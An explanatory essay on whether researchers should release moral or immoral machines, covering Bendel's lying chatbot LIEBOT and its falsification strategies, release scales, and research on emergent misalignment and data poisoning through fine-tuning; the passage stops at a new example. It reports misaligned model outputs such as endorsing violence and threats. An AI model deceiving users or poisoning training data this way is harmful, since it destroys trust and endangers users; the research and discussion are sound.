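# Should researchers withhold some moral or immoral machines from public release?

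## What moral and immoral machines are, and what releasing one means

Machine ethics is the field that studies and builds machines whose own behaviour is designed to follow or break moral rules. Its researchers have made chatbots that respond sensibly to a suicidal user, and a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. They have also made machines designed to do wrong, in order to learn from them. *The Liebot Project* (Bendel, Schwegler and Richards, 2016) describes an effort to build a chatbot that lies and to investigate the opportunities and risks of immoral machines. A critic might say the chatbot should never have been built, but once it worked, its makers had to decide who else could have it. They could keep it to themselves, publish a paper but hold back the program, or put the program online for anyone who wanted it.

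Machine ethics is a small part of AI ethics. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, separate it from the much larger branch that studies how human developers should behave when they design and deploy AI systems. Machine ethics studies how the systems themselves can behave ethically, which is partly philosophy (whose ethics should a machine follow?) and partly engineering. In 2009 Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen gave the field its standard term, "artificial moral agent", for a machine that takes moral considerations into account when it acts. Quite simple machines can qualify. Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, starts from an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner with a ladybird in its path. The robot will either suck the insect up or go round it, and anyone who thinks it wrong to kill animals without a reason will prefer, on moral grounds,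 that it go round.

A moral machine is one that somebody designed or trained to act by moral rules or judgements. Some, such as the 2013 chatbot GOODBOT, follow rules that their makers wrote down. GOODBOT grew out of a small test in which a student typed sentences such as "I want to kill myself" into existing chatbots and got mostly inappropriate replies. According to Robophilosophy's *A Look Back at GOODBOT*, a post on a website that covers Oliver Bendel's projects, GOODBOT escalated its responses through three levels, from follow-up questions and calming words to an emergency phone number. Other machines learn from examples, such as Delphi, a neural network that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) taught to give moral judgements in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They report that it handled new situations well, while off-the-shelf models judged poorly and showed unjust biases.

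### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

These machines can be moral in different senses. The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) gives the usual way of sorting them, from those that are moral only in a trivial sense to those that are moral in the way humans are.

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, such as a cockpit alarm that sounds when the aircraft comes too near the ground. An *explicit ethical agent* can pick out the ethically relevant facts of a situation and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. For an example, Moor turned to Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before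 they act. Misselhorn offers a more workable comparison with a chess program, which represents the position on the board, identifies the legal moves and calculates the most promising one. An explicit agent would do the same with moral considerations. A *full ethical agent* has these abilities as well as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example, and Moor doubted that any robot would qualify in the foreseeable future.

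The scheme also covers immoral agents, which matter more here. Misselhorn's example of an implicit immoral agent is a slot machine, which is designed to draw as much time and money from people as possible. Moor's example is a home computer that sends spam because a virus has infected it. He also imagines a program with the millennium bug that did good until the end of 1999 and harm from then on, though nobody had changed it.

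The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, had already allowed that one machine can belong to several kinds, and that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. GOODBOT, for example, gives out an emergency number automatically, much as the cockpit alarm sounds, but it also has to sort what users type by how serious it is, which is at least a little ethical information processing. The question of release doesn't depend on exactly which kind a machine is, since even a slot machine, which has no grasp of ethics, can drain people's money.

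### Three ways to be immoral

An immoral machine systematically breaks a moral rule, sometimes by design. The quickest way to make one is to reverse one of a moral machine's rules. The lying chatbot was made this way. Bendel (2020) explains in *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* that one of GOODBOT's seven overarching rules forbade lying except in special cases, and that the new bot followed the opposite rule. In such cases, the makers know about the immoral behavior because they built it in.

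Makers of machines that learn can be much less sure. A modern language model runs on its *weights*, a very large set of numbers learned in training, rather than on rules that someone wrote. Together, the weights determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. The common way to alter it is *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on its own customer letters so that it answers customers in the house style. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the expectation that fine-tuning on a narrow task should change how the model does that task and little else.

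In February 2025 researchers reported that language models fine-tuned on computer code with security holes gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Some answers endorsed authoritarianism and violence, and one suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired medication. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases where narrow training makes a model behave badly well outside the subject of the training.

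Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the bad behaviour spreads broadly but unevenly, so a model may go wrong far more often on some test questions than on others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which compares eight models across thirteen fine-tuning datasets, warns that two models with the same overall rate of bad answers may be misaligned in entirely different ways. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training quickly fixes such a model, but most of that apparent recovery vanished once Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. So a maker who discovers such a fault, retrains the model briefly and sees better scores should probably not assume that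 the fault is gone.

Training can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) describes Amazon's experimental hiring software, which learned to score job candidates from ten years of applications. Most of those applications had come from men, and the software discriminated against women as a result. Amazon shut the project down.

Other machines, like a hammer, break no rule themselves but can be used by people who do. Researchers call work that can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes *dual use*. Hagendorff attributes the problem to a mismatch between the intentions of an application's designers, who usually mean well, and those of some of its users, who do not. He gives the example of software that predicts depression from social media posts. A health service could use it to find people who need help, but an employer could use it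 to avoid hiring them. The employer's use would be immoral, but it is clearer to reserve "immoral machine" for a machine whose own behaviour breaks the rule.

The distinction between misuse and bad training is not always clear in practice. When Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, trolls bombarded it with racist and sexist language. Because Tay learned from its conversations, this misuse also trained it, and within a day an innocuous product had become an immoral machine that produced the same kind of language.

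### Why an immoral machine is not to blame

Calling a machine immoral describes what it does without implying that it deserves blame, a distinction nearly everyone in the field is careful to make. Moor would hold a robot causally responsible for harm, as a faulty brake is responsible for a crash, and the sensible response is then to repair it. Susan and Michael Anderson, two contributors to the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, say that ethical machines lack the qualities that let us hold humans morally responsible. They count this as an advantage because they want the people who designed and built a machine to be blamed for its bad behaviour.

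Robophilosophy's *Terms and Concepts Introduced by Oliver Bendel* defines Bendel's term "proxy morality" as an arrangement in which a machine carries out moral rules that humans have set, without consciousness or responsibility of its own. On this account, a lying chatbot lies on behalf of its creators. Robophilosophy's *Manipulated Chatbots as Munchausen Machines* quotes Bendel's view that a model that invents falsehoods is not a lying machine in the strict sense, because nobody can show an intention behind the falsehood.

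Misselhorn agrees that the moral qualities of a watch or a slot machine come entirely from its designers, but she thinks this becomes less plausible as machines grow more capable. The programmers of AlphaGo, which beat some of the world's best players at the board game Go, could not have anticipated its every move or beaten it themselves. She concludes that "agent" is a fair word for such a system, though being an agent is still far from being to blame. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the Poulsen paper, goes further and expects AI with human-level intelligence to reach the status of a person, which would reopen the question of whether a machine can be to blame. The arguments about the machines in this debate do not depend on his being right.

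### Release as a scale

Releasing a machine means giving people outside the group that made it access to the machine, or to whatever they would need to rebuild it. Hagendorff divides release into eight grades of availability, from a bare idea to a finished product, though people often talk as if it were a yes-or-no choice. The right-hand column below applies his grades to a chatbot that someone has trained to lie.

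| What the makers publish | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|
| The mere idea | Learn that somebody thinks it possible, and start from nothing |
| A concept paper | Follow the general approach, but work out every step alone |
| Pseudocode (the program's logic in outline) | Write a working version, given programming skill and patience with the settings |
| A detailed paper | Repeat the method closely, after collecting data and paying for the training |
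| The training data | Fine-tune another model on the same lies, with no need to invent any |
| The trained model, with its weights | Run the liar at once, and fine-tune it for a new purpose |
| The source code | Inspect, change and rebuild the whole system |
| A ready-made product | Use it with no technical skill at all |

The scale is based on the principle that the less the makers share, the more expertise a stranger needs to reproduce their work. Expertise is scarce, so each detail they withhold reduces the number of people who could misuse the work. Even the lowest level of sharing carries some risk, because learning that something can be done may be enough to prompt a capable person to try it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an "idea hazard".

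Some researchers publish part of their work and withhold the rest. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm released only pseudocode for Pluribus, a poker program that is stronger than professional players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They judged that the risk to the poker community and the companies that run online games outweighed the benefits of releasing the code. The team behind Face2Face, a method for making synthetic video, described its work in papers but did not release the code.

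Hagendorff recognises that even eight grades are a simplification. Code with comments is easier to reuse than code without, a stranger may need expensive hardware, and a paper may or may not give the hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). He also ranks source code above trained models, which seems the wrong order for a large language model if the two are released separately. The weights can be run with widely available software, but someone with only the code would face an enormous training bill. The ranking makes better sense if it is cumulative, so that anyone who publishes the code has already published the model.

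The top grade, a product, can be a file that people download or a hosted service, where the model stays on its owner's computers and users only send it text and receive replies. The difference matters a great deal because the owner can withdraw a hosted service, correct a fault for every user at once, or shut out a user who abuses it. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a hosted service, after one day when it began producing racist messages, and its users had no copy to keep running. These controls don't undo harm already done, and they work only as long as nobody has copied the weights.

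Makers lose that kind of control over a model once its weights are published. The weights are a file, and Hagendorff says that people can copy digital goods at virtually no cost and pass them on with few or no traces. Anyone with a copy can run it without the maker's permission or knowledge, and can fine-tune it to remove any restraint the maker put in. The maker can delete the original and ask others to delete their copies, but cannot reach those copies. For example, the developers of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes, stopped offering it shortly after release, but people went on using it through various online platforms.

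People disagree about what makers should do, given that some of these steps are irreversible. Bendel builds immoral machines to learn from them and keeps them in his laboratory. Advocates of open publication reply that people and lawmakers can take precautions only against machines they know about. Others would not build certain machines, since nobody can steal, leak or misuse a machine that does not exist. A fourth group wants makers to assess the likely harm before publication, then widen access in stages and stop if serious misuse appears.

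## The view that immoral machines should be built but kept in the laboratory

Oliver Bendel trained in philosophy and information systems and teaches at the FHNW School of Business in Switzerland, where he and his students build machines for machine ethics. Robophilosophy's post *Moral and Immoral Machines* summarizes his view that ethics should explore both good and evil and, like any science, aim at knowledge, and that it does not have to produce the good. He therefore builds both moral and immoral machines, but keeps the immoral ones in his laboratory. When the post was written, he had come up with thirteen machines since 2012, and nine of them existed.

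In Teachtoday's *The moral of the machine*, Bendel says an ethicist needn't be good, just as a physician needn't be healthy, because the job is to know the subject. In *Chatbots als Artefakte der Maschinenethik*, Bendel (2018) rejects the view, held by some, that machine ethics is a campaign to make every machine moral. He thinks researchers may create an evil machine in the laboratory simply to study evil, in machines and in humans, even if they never do any good with it. He would personally like his own machines to be of some use.

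Bendel doesn't set this out as a formal argument, but its strongest version starts from the premise that lying machines are coming whether or not ethicists build them. In *Wenn ein Chatbot zum Lügenbot wird*, Bendel (2015) had already argued that someone could build a lying chatbot and that people ran a real risk of meeting one. Anyone who wants to fight such machines has to know how they work, and building one is a good way to find out. The harm falls mainly on people who trust the machine without knowing what it is. Bendel told Teachtoday that constant lying is bad because it destroys trust in friendships, groups and whole societies, and that a lying machine on a web page can do just as much damage. A tester who has asked to talk to a liar knows what he is getting, so a laboratory should be able to collect most of the knowledge while causing very little of the harm.

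His three best-known chatbots show how well this works in practice.

### GOODBOT and its seven rules

The idea for the lying machine came from one line in the specification of an honest one. Before the GOODBOT project began, Bendel (2013) published seven rules for a chatbot that would be morally beyond reproach without being a spoilsport. He called them a first attempt and gave a reason for each.

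| Rule for GOODBOT | Bendel's reason |
|---|---|
| It makes clear that it is a machine | The user should not slip into an illusory world |
| It takes the user's problems seriously and helps where it can | The conversation must never make a situation worse |
| It does not hurt the user by its looks, gestures or words | An avatar that mocks a nationality, or jokes about the user's name, does damage |
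| It does not lie, or makes clear that it is lying | A conversation of this kind depends on trust |
| It is no moralist and indulges in "cyber-hedonism" | It should be witty, quick company |
| It is no snitch and does not evaluate the user's chats | People can abuse the system, and the user should be safe and feel safe |
| It nudges the user back to reality after a while | Too much time may have gone by online, though a user in real trouble should not be sent away |

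The fourth rule can conflict with the third, because the truth can hurt. Looking up a user's location to find the right emergency number also resembles the snooping that the sixth rule forbids. Three students built GOODBOT, the moral machine, in 2013 and 2014, before anyone had built the immoral one. Heise's *The GOODBOT Project* describes how they dealt with both conflicts. They allowed the chatbot to lie where the truth would hurt the user, and to evaluate chats only to improve its own statements and questions.

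GOODBOT starts by asking for the user's name, age, gender and place of residence, and a few facts about their situation and interests. It makes a first estimate from the answers, and the user's age or work situation may already count as a warning sign. It then adds points only when a message matches an entry on a list the students wrote, such as "suicide", "rampage" or "I have lost my job". While the total stays low, it chats normally using a standard knowledge base.

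If the total reaches a risky level, GOODBOT moves up its three levels, from questions and calming words to the emergency number. With an internet connection, it would also use the user's IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet and roughly reveals its location) to choose a suitable hotline and offer to open its website.

That connection remained largely hypothetical. GOODBOT ran locally on a computer, which Bendel concedes made it hardly fit for practical use. He also doesn't claim that it was the best possible solution, since he can't rule out that its output might give a troubled user a dangerous idea. The moral machine therefore never got far from the laboratory, for technical reasons rather than on principle, and anyone it might have helped went without that help.

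### LIEBOT and its strategies

Bendel had been thinking since 2013 about machines that systematically tell untruths, which he named "Munchausen machines" after the baron of the tall stories. A mild example would be a weather report that shows 20 degrees in Basel when the temperature is 19, because 20 sounds better to tourists. In 2016 his student Kevin Schwegler programmed a far more ambitious one, LIEBOT.

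GOODBOT's rule against lying is easy to reverse on paper, but the reversed rule is harder to carry out, because a program that lies reliably needs a true answer to start from. When a user asked LIEBOT a question, it searched the internet for an answer that was probably correct, then altered it using one of seven strategies, some of which had sub-strategies. The simplest was negation, which changed "is" to "is not". Others replaced a term in the true sentence with another, sometimes in several steps and with the help of outside services. Schwegler had connected LIEBOT to search engines, the chatbot Cleverbot, and WordNet, a Princeton University database of relationships between English words.

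One of these procedures, which Bendel describes as a kind of ping-pong with Yahoo, used sections of the service such as "People also search for". In the summer of 2016, according to Robophilosophy, LIEBOT used information from Yahoo in several steps to produce the claim that Donald Trump was President of the United States. It may have started with the true answer, Barack Obama, and taken Trump's name from a list of people whom users also looked up. The claim was false at the time but became true the following January. Bendel says that some of the strategies were risky and others dead certain. The example suggests that some were risky partly because a program that swaps names without understanding them can produce a true statement by accident.

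LIEBOT's makers set it to lie in about 80 per cent of cases, which makes it harder for users to work out the truth from its answers. If a chatbot negated every true statement, a user who knew this could simply remove the "not". Occasional honest answers make that method unreliable, and substituting a false name defeats it more thoroughly, because knowing that a name is wrong doesn't reveal the right one.

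LIEBOT could use a small store of ready-made lies and half-truths on two subjects, energy drinks and Basel as a tourist destination. *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* explains that selected strategies could turn these into new lies, and that LIEBOT occasionally told the original lie unchanged.

The chatbot's animated avatar also signalled lies by growing a long nose when the chatbot used one strategy and blushing when it used another. Bendel (2017), in *Softwareroboter in der Informationsgesellschaft*, says that the avatar helped users spot the lies. A fraudster who copied the program would presumably leave these signals out.

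### What the liar taught its makers

Bendel's main claim for the project is that it taught him how to build chatbots people can trust. Netzwoche (2018) reports the claim in an article on the next chatbot, which was to use LIEBOT's results to become more reliable, and *Das LIEBOT-Projekt* extends it to voice assistants. The claim has some logic, since working out seven ways to corrupt a true answer also shows where an honest chatbot might go wrong.

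The project drew up advice for programmers and users. For the lessons on trustworthiness, Bendel refers readers to *Die Stunde der Wahrheit* (Bendel 2016), an article in a business magazine without peer review. Two lessons also appear in his plans for later work. One is that a chatbot connected to the internet is only as good as its outside sources, so its makers must choose them carefully. The other is that they need a way to predict its output, for instance through further rules or lists of things it must not say. Bendel thinks such measures would easily have prevented the racist messages of Microsoft's Tay.

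The second lesson was that LIEBOT's makers could no longer foresee what it would produce, except when it fell back on its small store of lies, even though it was a simple program that didn't learn from its conversations. The German newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* tested it for hours and asked it who Angela Merkel was. LIEBOT replied that she was the Chancellor and the best rapper in the world. The answer surprised the makers, and they could not explain it offhand.

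This is probably the best evidence for Bendel's insistence on building these machines. An argument on paper can show that a lying chatbot is possible, but it's hard to see how one would have produced the rapping Chancellor. The claim about trustworthiness has weaker support, because the maker of an honest chatbot could work out that sources matter without first building a dishonest one, and Bendel's chapter reports no test in which a chatbot built on these lessons proved more reliable than one built without them.

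LIEBOT attracted far more attention than GOODBOT from both journalists and other researchers. Bendel (2018), in *Das GOODBOT-Projekt*, takes this as a sign that evil fascinates people, even in a rather cute form.

### BESTBOT, a moral machine with an immoral side

BESTBOT, which Bendel's team began in March 2018, was meant to combine GOODBOT's purpose with LIEBOT's connections to the internet. GOODBOT could recognise a problem only if the user typed it. BESTBOT also uses a camera, which was meant to help it notice more. According to The Decoder's *The chatbot dilemma*, if a user writes that all is well but looks sad, BESTBOT points out the mismatch, though it gives more weight to what the user wrote than to their face. Like GOODBOT, it can escalate the exchange to an emergency number.

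The camera supports GOODBOT's second rule, to take the user's problems seriously, but undermines the sixth, not to be a snitch. Software that can recognize a sad face can also help identify people, classify them and keep them under surveillance. In *The Bestbot project*, Bendel, Studer and Richards (2019) therefore call BESTBOT a moral machine with some immoral implications, especially for privacy and people's control over their own data. Elsewhere, Bendel makes the stronger claim that this moral machine contains an immoral one, and that the user may sacrifice a great deal for protection, above all if somebody else gains access to the system.

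Bendel's team tried to limit the danger. BESTBOT asks for consent, explains what it does with the data, lets the user delete all of it, and has a rule against passing it to third parties. The researchers judged that under these conditions the benefits outweighed the risks. But Bendel told The Decoder that large companies were very unlikely to give their users the same freedom, and that people should be wary of such chatbots because they can't know who is behind them.

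This is a problem for a policy of keeping immoral machines in the laboratory and releasing moral ones. BESTBOT was designed as a moral machine and follows more rules than GOODBOT did, but anyone who obtained its code could remove the consent question and the delete function and keep the face recognition. LIEBOT, which was designed to be immoral, gave out false trivia and displayed a growing nose. If the aim is to prevent harm, there seems to be a stronger case for keeping BESTBOT in the laboratory than LIEBOT.

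Bendel acknowledges BESTBOT's dark side, and says his team created the danger in the laboratory on purpose so that people could examine and discuss it. He treats the machine much as he treats the liar. He also opposes some moral machines. He wants self-driving cars to brake for animals, including small ones, when the road is clear, but not to choose between possible human victims by counting them or by comparing their age, sex or health. A car that did so to save as many lives as possible would be following a moral principle, and many people would call it a moral machine, but Bendel would still keep that ability off the road. He therefore judges machines more by their likely consequences than by the label "moral" or "immoral", and the rule would be easier to defend if it were also based more on consequences than on the label.

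### What actually stayed in the laboratory

LIEBOT was kept in the laboratory but depended on the internet for nearly everything it said. The public had no access to it, though about fifty people got access for tests after asking by email. Bendel doesn't describe any checks on who they were, but he says one must consider under what circumstances anyone may release such a machine into the world.

On Hagendorff's scale of availability, the project made its idea and method public but withheld the working product and, judging from Bendel's account, the source code. Bendel presented the project in Kraków in 2016 and at Stanford University in 2017, where it was the subject of a peer-reviewed paper by Bendel and Richards (2017), in *Towards Kant Machines*. His later chapter names the programming language, the software framework and several of the outside services, and explains how negation and substitution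 worked.

A stranger would therefore have had to rebuild LIEBOT, which was an obstacle but not a large one. The original was programmed by a single student, who wrote his bachelor's thesis on the dangers of lying bots. Anyone with similar skills could have followed the published description, and programming only the negations would have been enough to produce cruder lies.

Even so, withholding LIEBOT kept people from coming across it on a web page and taking it for an honest source, which was the harm that mattered most in the argument for keeping it in the laboratory. Bendel's laboratory controlled who talked to the machine but did not try to keep its workings secret. That is sensible for a machine that does harm by being mistaken for something else, but it would be a poor arrangement for one that a malicious reader could rebuild from the paper and immediately use to do serious damage. LIEBOT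 was too harmless to show what Bendel would do in that case.

The machine didn't last long anyway, because some of the services it relied on disappeared and the project had no budget for repairs. Bendel writes that all he could do was leave its remains on an Amazon server. A program that needed no outside services would have been much harder to take out of use if one of the fifty testers had obtained a copy.

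Bendel himself names another danger, that something leaves the laboratory because companies, governments or users want it. (Some AI systems have since acted outside the laboratory without anyone releasing them.) In Kraków, he and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin discussed whether researchers may build deceptive machines. Both said yes, for very different reasons. Arkin, who had studied squirrels and transferred their deceptive behaviour to robots, does research for the military. Bendel wants to understand lying machines so that people can fight them, and says that LIEBOT, unlike Arkin's prototypes, is not meant for use in a war. They disagree about what should happen to deceptive machines afterwards, and permission to build them in a laboratory does not settle that.

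### Language models as lying machines

Bendel built LIEBOT to demonstrate that a dialogue system could spread falsehoods, which no longer needs demonstrating. Robophilosophy's post on manipulated chatbots remarks that such systems seem to be everywhere in the form of large language models. According to the post, models that merely invent things are not lying machines in Bendel's strict sense, because no intention can be proven, but chatbots that somebody has manipulated come very close to LIEBOT, whose intention also came from the people who programmed it.

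The post also claims that ChatGPT and similar systems pursue a political agenda and show an ideological tendency, but it gives no evidence for either charge. The two are different, because a model can pick up a tendency from its training data without anyone intending it, while an agenda requires someone who wants the model to lean that way. By Bendel's own test, only an agenda would make ChatGPT a machine like LIEBOT, and showing that there is one would require evidence of what its makers intended.

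If he is right about manipulated chatbots, the lying machines that matter most are already in public use, outside his laboratory's control. That gives researchers more reason to study such machines, since there is more to defend against, but less reason to lock up a small home-made one, at least if it can do nothing that the public ones can't.

Bendel's own students now build chatbots differently too. Robophilosophy's *Abstracts* describes Miss Tammy, a moral machine that Myriam Rellstab and Bendel made between February 2024 and February 2025 by customising OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it written instructions and a collection of netiquettes, the rules of good conduct that online communities draw up. They didn't have to program scores and levels of escalation, as GOODBOT's makers did. In tests with pupils aged 14 to 16, Miss Tammy did significantly better than the standard model on politeness,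 appropriateness and clarity. A student who wanted a lying chatbot could presumably try the opposite instructions, and the result would depend largely on the safeguards of the company that runs the model. Bendel could then withhold the instructions, perhaps a page of text, but the machine would be on the company's computers.

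## The view that such machines should be published openly

Bendel published the method behind LIEBOT but withheld the program. Many researchers in machine learning would have published both. Hagendorff, who wants to limit this practice, writes that the field embraces open access and that scientists often share details of their models, or even their complete source code, on public platforms.

Four arguments support openly publishing machines that behave badly. Other researchers can check the result. Defenders can examine the machine and prepare for it. Universities and small groups can take part in work that would otherwise belong to a few rich companies. The public learns what is possible, including things that companies and governments may already know. These arguments don't all require publishing the same thing. A paper is enough to warn people, but researchers need a model's weights to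 study what goes on inside it.

### Others can check the result

Emergent misalignment is a good test of the first argument because many groups have tried to repeat it. Betley and colleagues (2025) first reported the effect, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026. They tested several models, but their best-known result concerns GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. Betley and colleagues had adapted the data from a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, so the discovery depended on other people's data.

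After the training, GPT-4o sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or argued for wiping out humanity. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that in the original study 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned on a set of eight questions, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Betley's team picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, which probably explains much of the difference. As a control, the team trained another copy on secure code, and only the copy trained on insecure code became misaligned. Without that comparison, a critic could have blamed fine-tuning in general, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

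Schreiber and Goldstein, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, then repeated the experiment. On the eight original questions, their copy of GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for the copy trained on secure code. The effect is therefore real, but they found it at well under half the best-known figure. It was largest when they asked the model about its wishes or what it would do as ruler of the world, and it almost disappeared when a user complained about her husband.

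Schreiber and Goldstein also tried twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained these on secure and insecure code and had each one complete 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both of the training runs that Schreiber and Goldstein compared. Both models are very large, with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

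That result seems to conflict with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the simplest setting in which the effect appears. A *model organism*, by analogy with the laboratory mouse, is a model that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait to study it. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Turner's team tested models as small as 0.5 billion parameters and found that a 14-billion-parameter model could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while 99 per cent of its answers remained coherent.

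The training data probably explains most of the conflict. Turner's team induced the effect with bad advice, which seems to trigger it much more strongly than bad code does. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched from insecure code to reckless medical advice, all twelve of their open models became misaligned, including the small ones. They caution that reckless medical advice is close in subject to test questions about safety and harm, so the tests may partly have measured what the models were directly taught.

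*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds stronger controls. For twelve of its thirteen harmful datasets, the researchers trained a matching model on the same requests with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. They also found that the original test, Betley's eight questions, can make misaligned models appear safe. Averaged over their eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of zero on those questions but raised discriminatory answers by 18 per cent of the maximum possible increase.

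Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models are more susceptible, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. They could both be right, because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the other study has 70 billion.

Most of this work reused questions and data. Wang and colleagues took the original coding requests and 44 of the test questions, and the two later studies also took the questions. None of them needed Betley's misaligned GPT-4o, because they trained their own misaligned models. Researchers also reuse finished model organisms. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which approaches the problem through the models' weights, mentions a study by Tice and colleagues that used the same three organisms. Tice and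 colleagues varied the data on which a model first learns language and found that all four of their variants still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Because both studies used the same organisms, readers can compare the results without wondering whether the models were different.

Open publication also spread faulty test questions, though it let outsiders find the faults. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* criticizes researchers for continuing to find new ways to cause the effect while barely changing how they measured it. Most of them reused a small set of questions from earlier work, including its faults.

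### Defenders can prepare

The second argument is that people can only guard against a fault they can study. After this fault turned up in OpenAI's own GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues at the company examined the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down in the misaligned versions reduced their misbehaviour.

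This suggests an explanation for the whole effect. A language model learns to imitate many characters from its initial training text, including villains. Training it to write bad code or give bad advice strengthens its tendency to act like a villain, because a villain would do such things, and that tendency carries over to its answers to other questions.

The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the ordinary test for misalignment. A company that monitored the feature might catch a bad batch of data before any user noticed. The team also repaired the model by training it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a related remedy, in which researchers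 strengthen features that the harmful training had weakened.

Schreiber and Goldstein offer an easier defence, which is to stop training earlier. In five of seven cases where training on insecure code made an open model misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learnt about its task.

Later work has made these defences look less secure. Rao and colleagues found that quick repair was largely illusory, and also put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their own remedy, stopping training early, by instructing the models to behave badly. Under those instructions, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the fully trained version and about twice as often as the version trained on secure code. Dubiński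 and colleagues (2026) found that several common remedies leave misalignment that particular contexts can trigger. A company that had trusted the first results would have been wrong about how safe its models were, and it would probably have taken longer to find out if nobody else could run the tests.

The same publications can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could poison a model by adding bad examples to its training data, perhaps through a company's own fine-tuning service. Data that is wrong but looks innocent might get past filters designed to catch malicious material. Before 2025, an attacker had little reason to expect that training a model on bad car maintenance advice could make it recommend robbing a bank, but that finding is now public.

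Publication helps defence only if defenders act on it at least as quickly as attackers do. Samuel (2019) mentions in *Is openness in AI research always the answer?* that researchers could improve defenders' chances by holding back the code for a set period while others build a tool to counter it. This delay suits a classifier or a generator of fake text, because a detector might be ready in time. It suits emergent misalignment less well, because the defence is better training practice, which every organisation that fine-tunes models has to hear about.

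### Researchers outside rich companies can take part

Wang and colleagues could look inside GPT-4o, train their tool on a sample of the text that GPT-4o had learnt from, and experiment on a version without safety training. Outsiders can read their conclusions but can't do any of this themselves.

Researchers can study open models instead. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the University of Bonn, used four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They too found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakens those linked to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. By adjusting single features, they could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases, or return a misaligned one almost to normal.

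Unlike OpenAI's team, they also searched a million documents from an open collection of training text for the passages most closely connected with the harmful features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power, which supports the idea that the model learns its bad characters from ordinary human writing. A university group could not have done this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI has published neither its weights nor its training text.

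Money still limits what such groups can do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a paper from ETH Zürich, reports 104 harmful training runs, one for each pairing of model and dataset, which the team could not afford to repeat. Its margins of error therefore exclude random variation between runs. Releasing trained model organisms would save other groups some of this expense, and small ones would help most. A model with 0.5 billion parameters runs on an ordinary laptop and contains too little knowledge to be of much use to a criminal.

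Hagendorff worries about the same development, which he calls "deskilling". As free software, training data and ready-made tools spread, people need less knowledge to use machine learning, so more amateurs with bad intentions can use it. Anyone, not only well-meaning scientists, can download a model posted on a public website. The argument from participation is therefore convincing for a small model that recommends robbing banks, but much weaker for a machine that would give an amateur a dangerous skill.

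### The public learns what is possible

The best-known defence of publishing as a warning concerns a 2017 announcement by two Stanford researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, that software could tell gay from straight people by photographs of their faces. Their classifier is dual-use rather than immoral, but like the maker of an immoral machine, they had to decide whether to tell the world about something that could hurt people.

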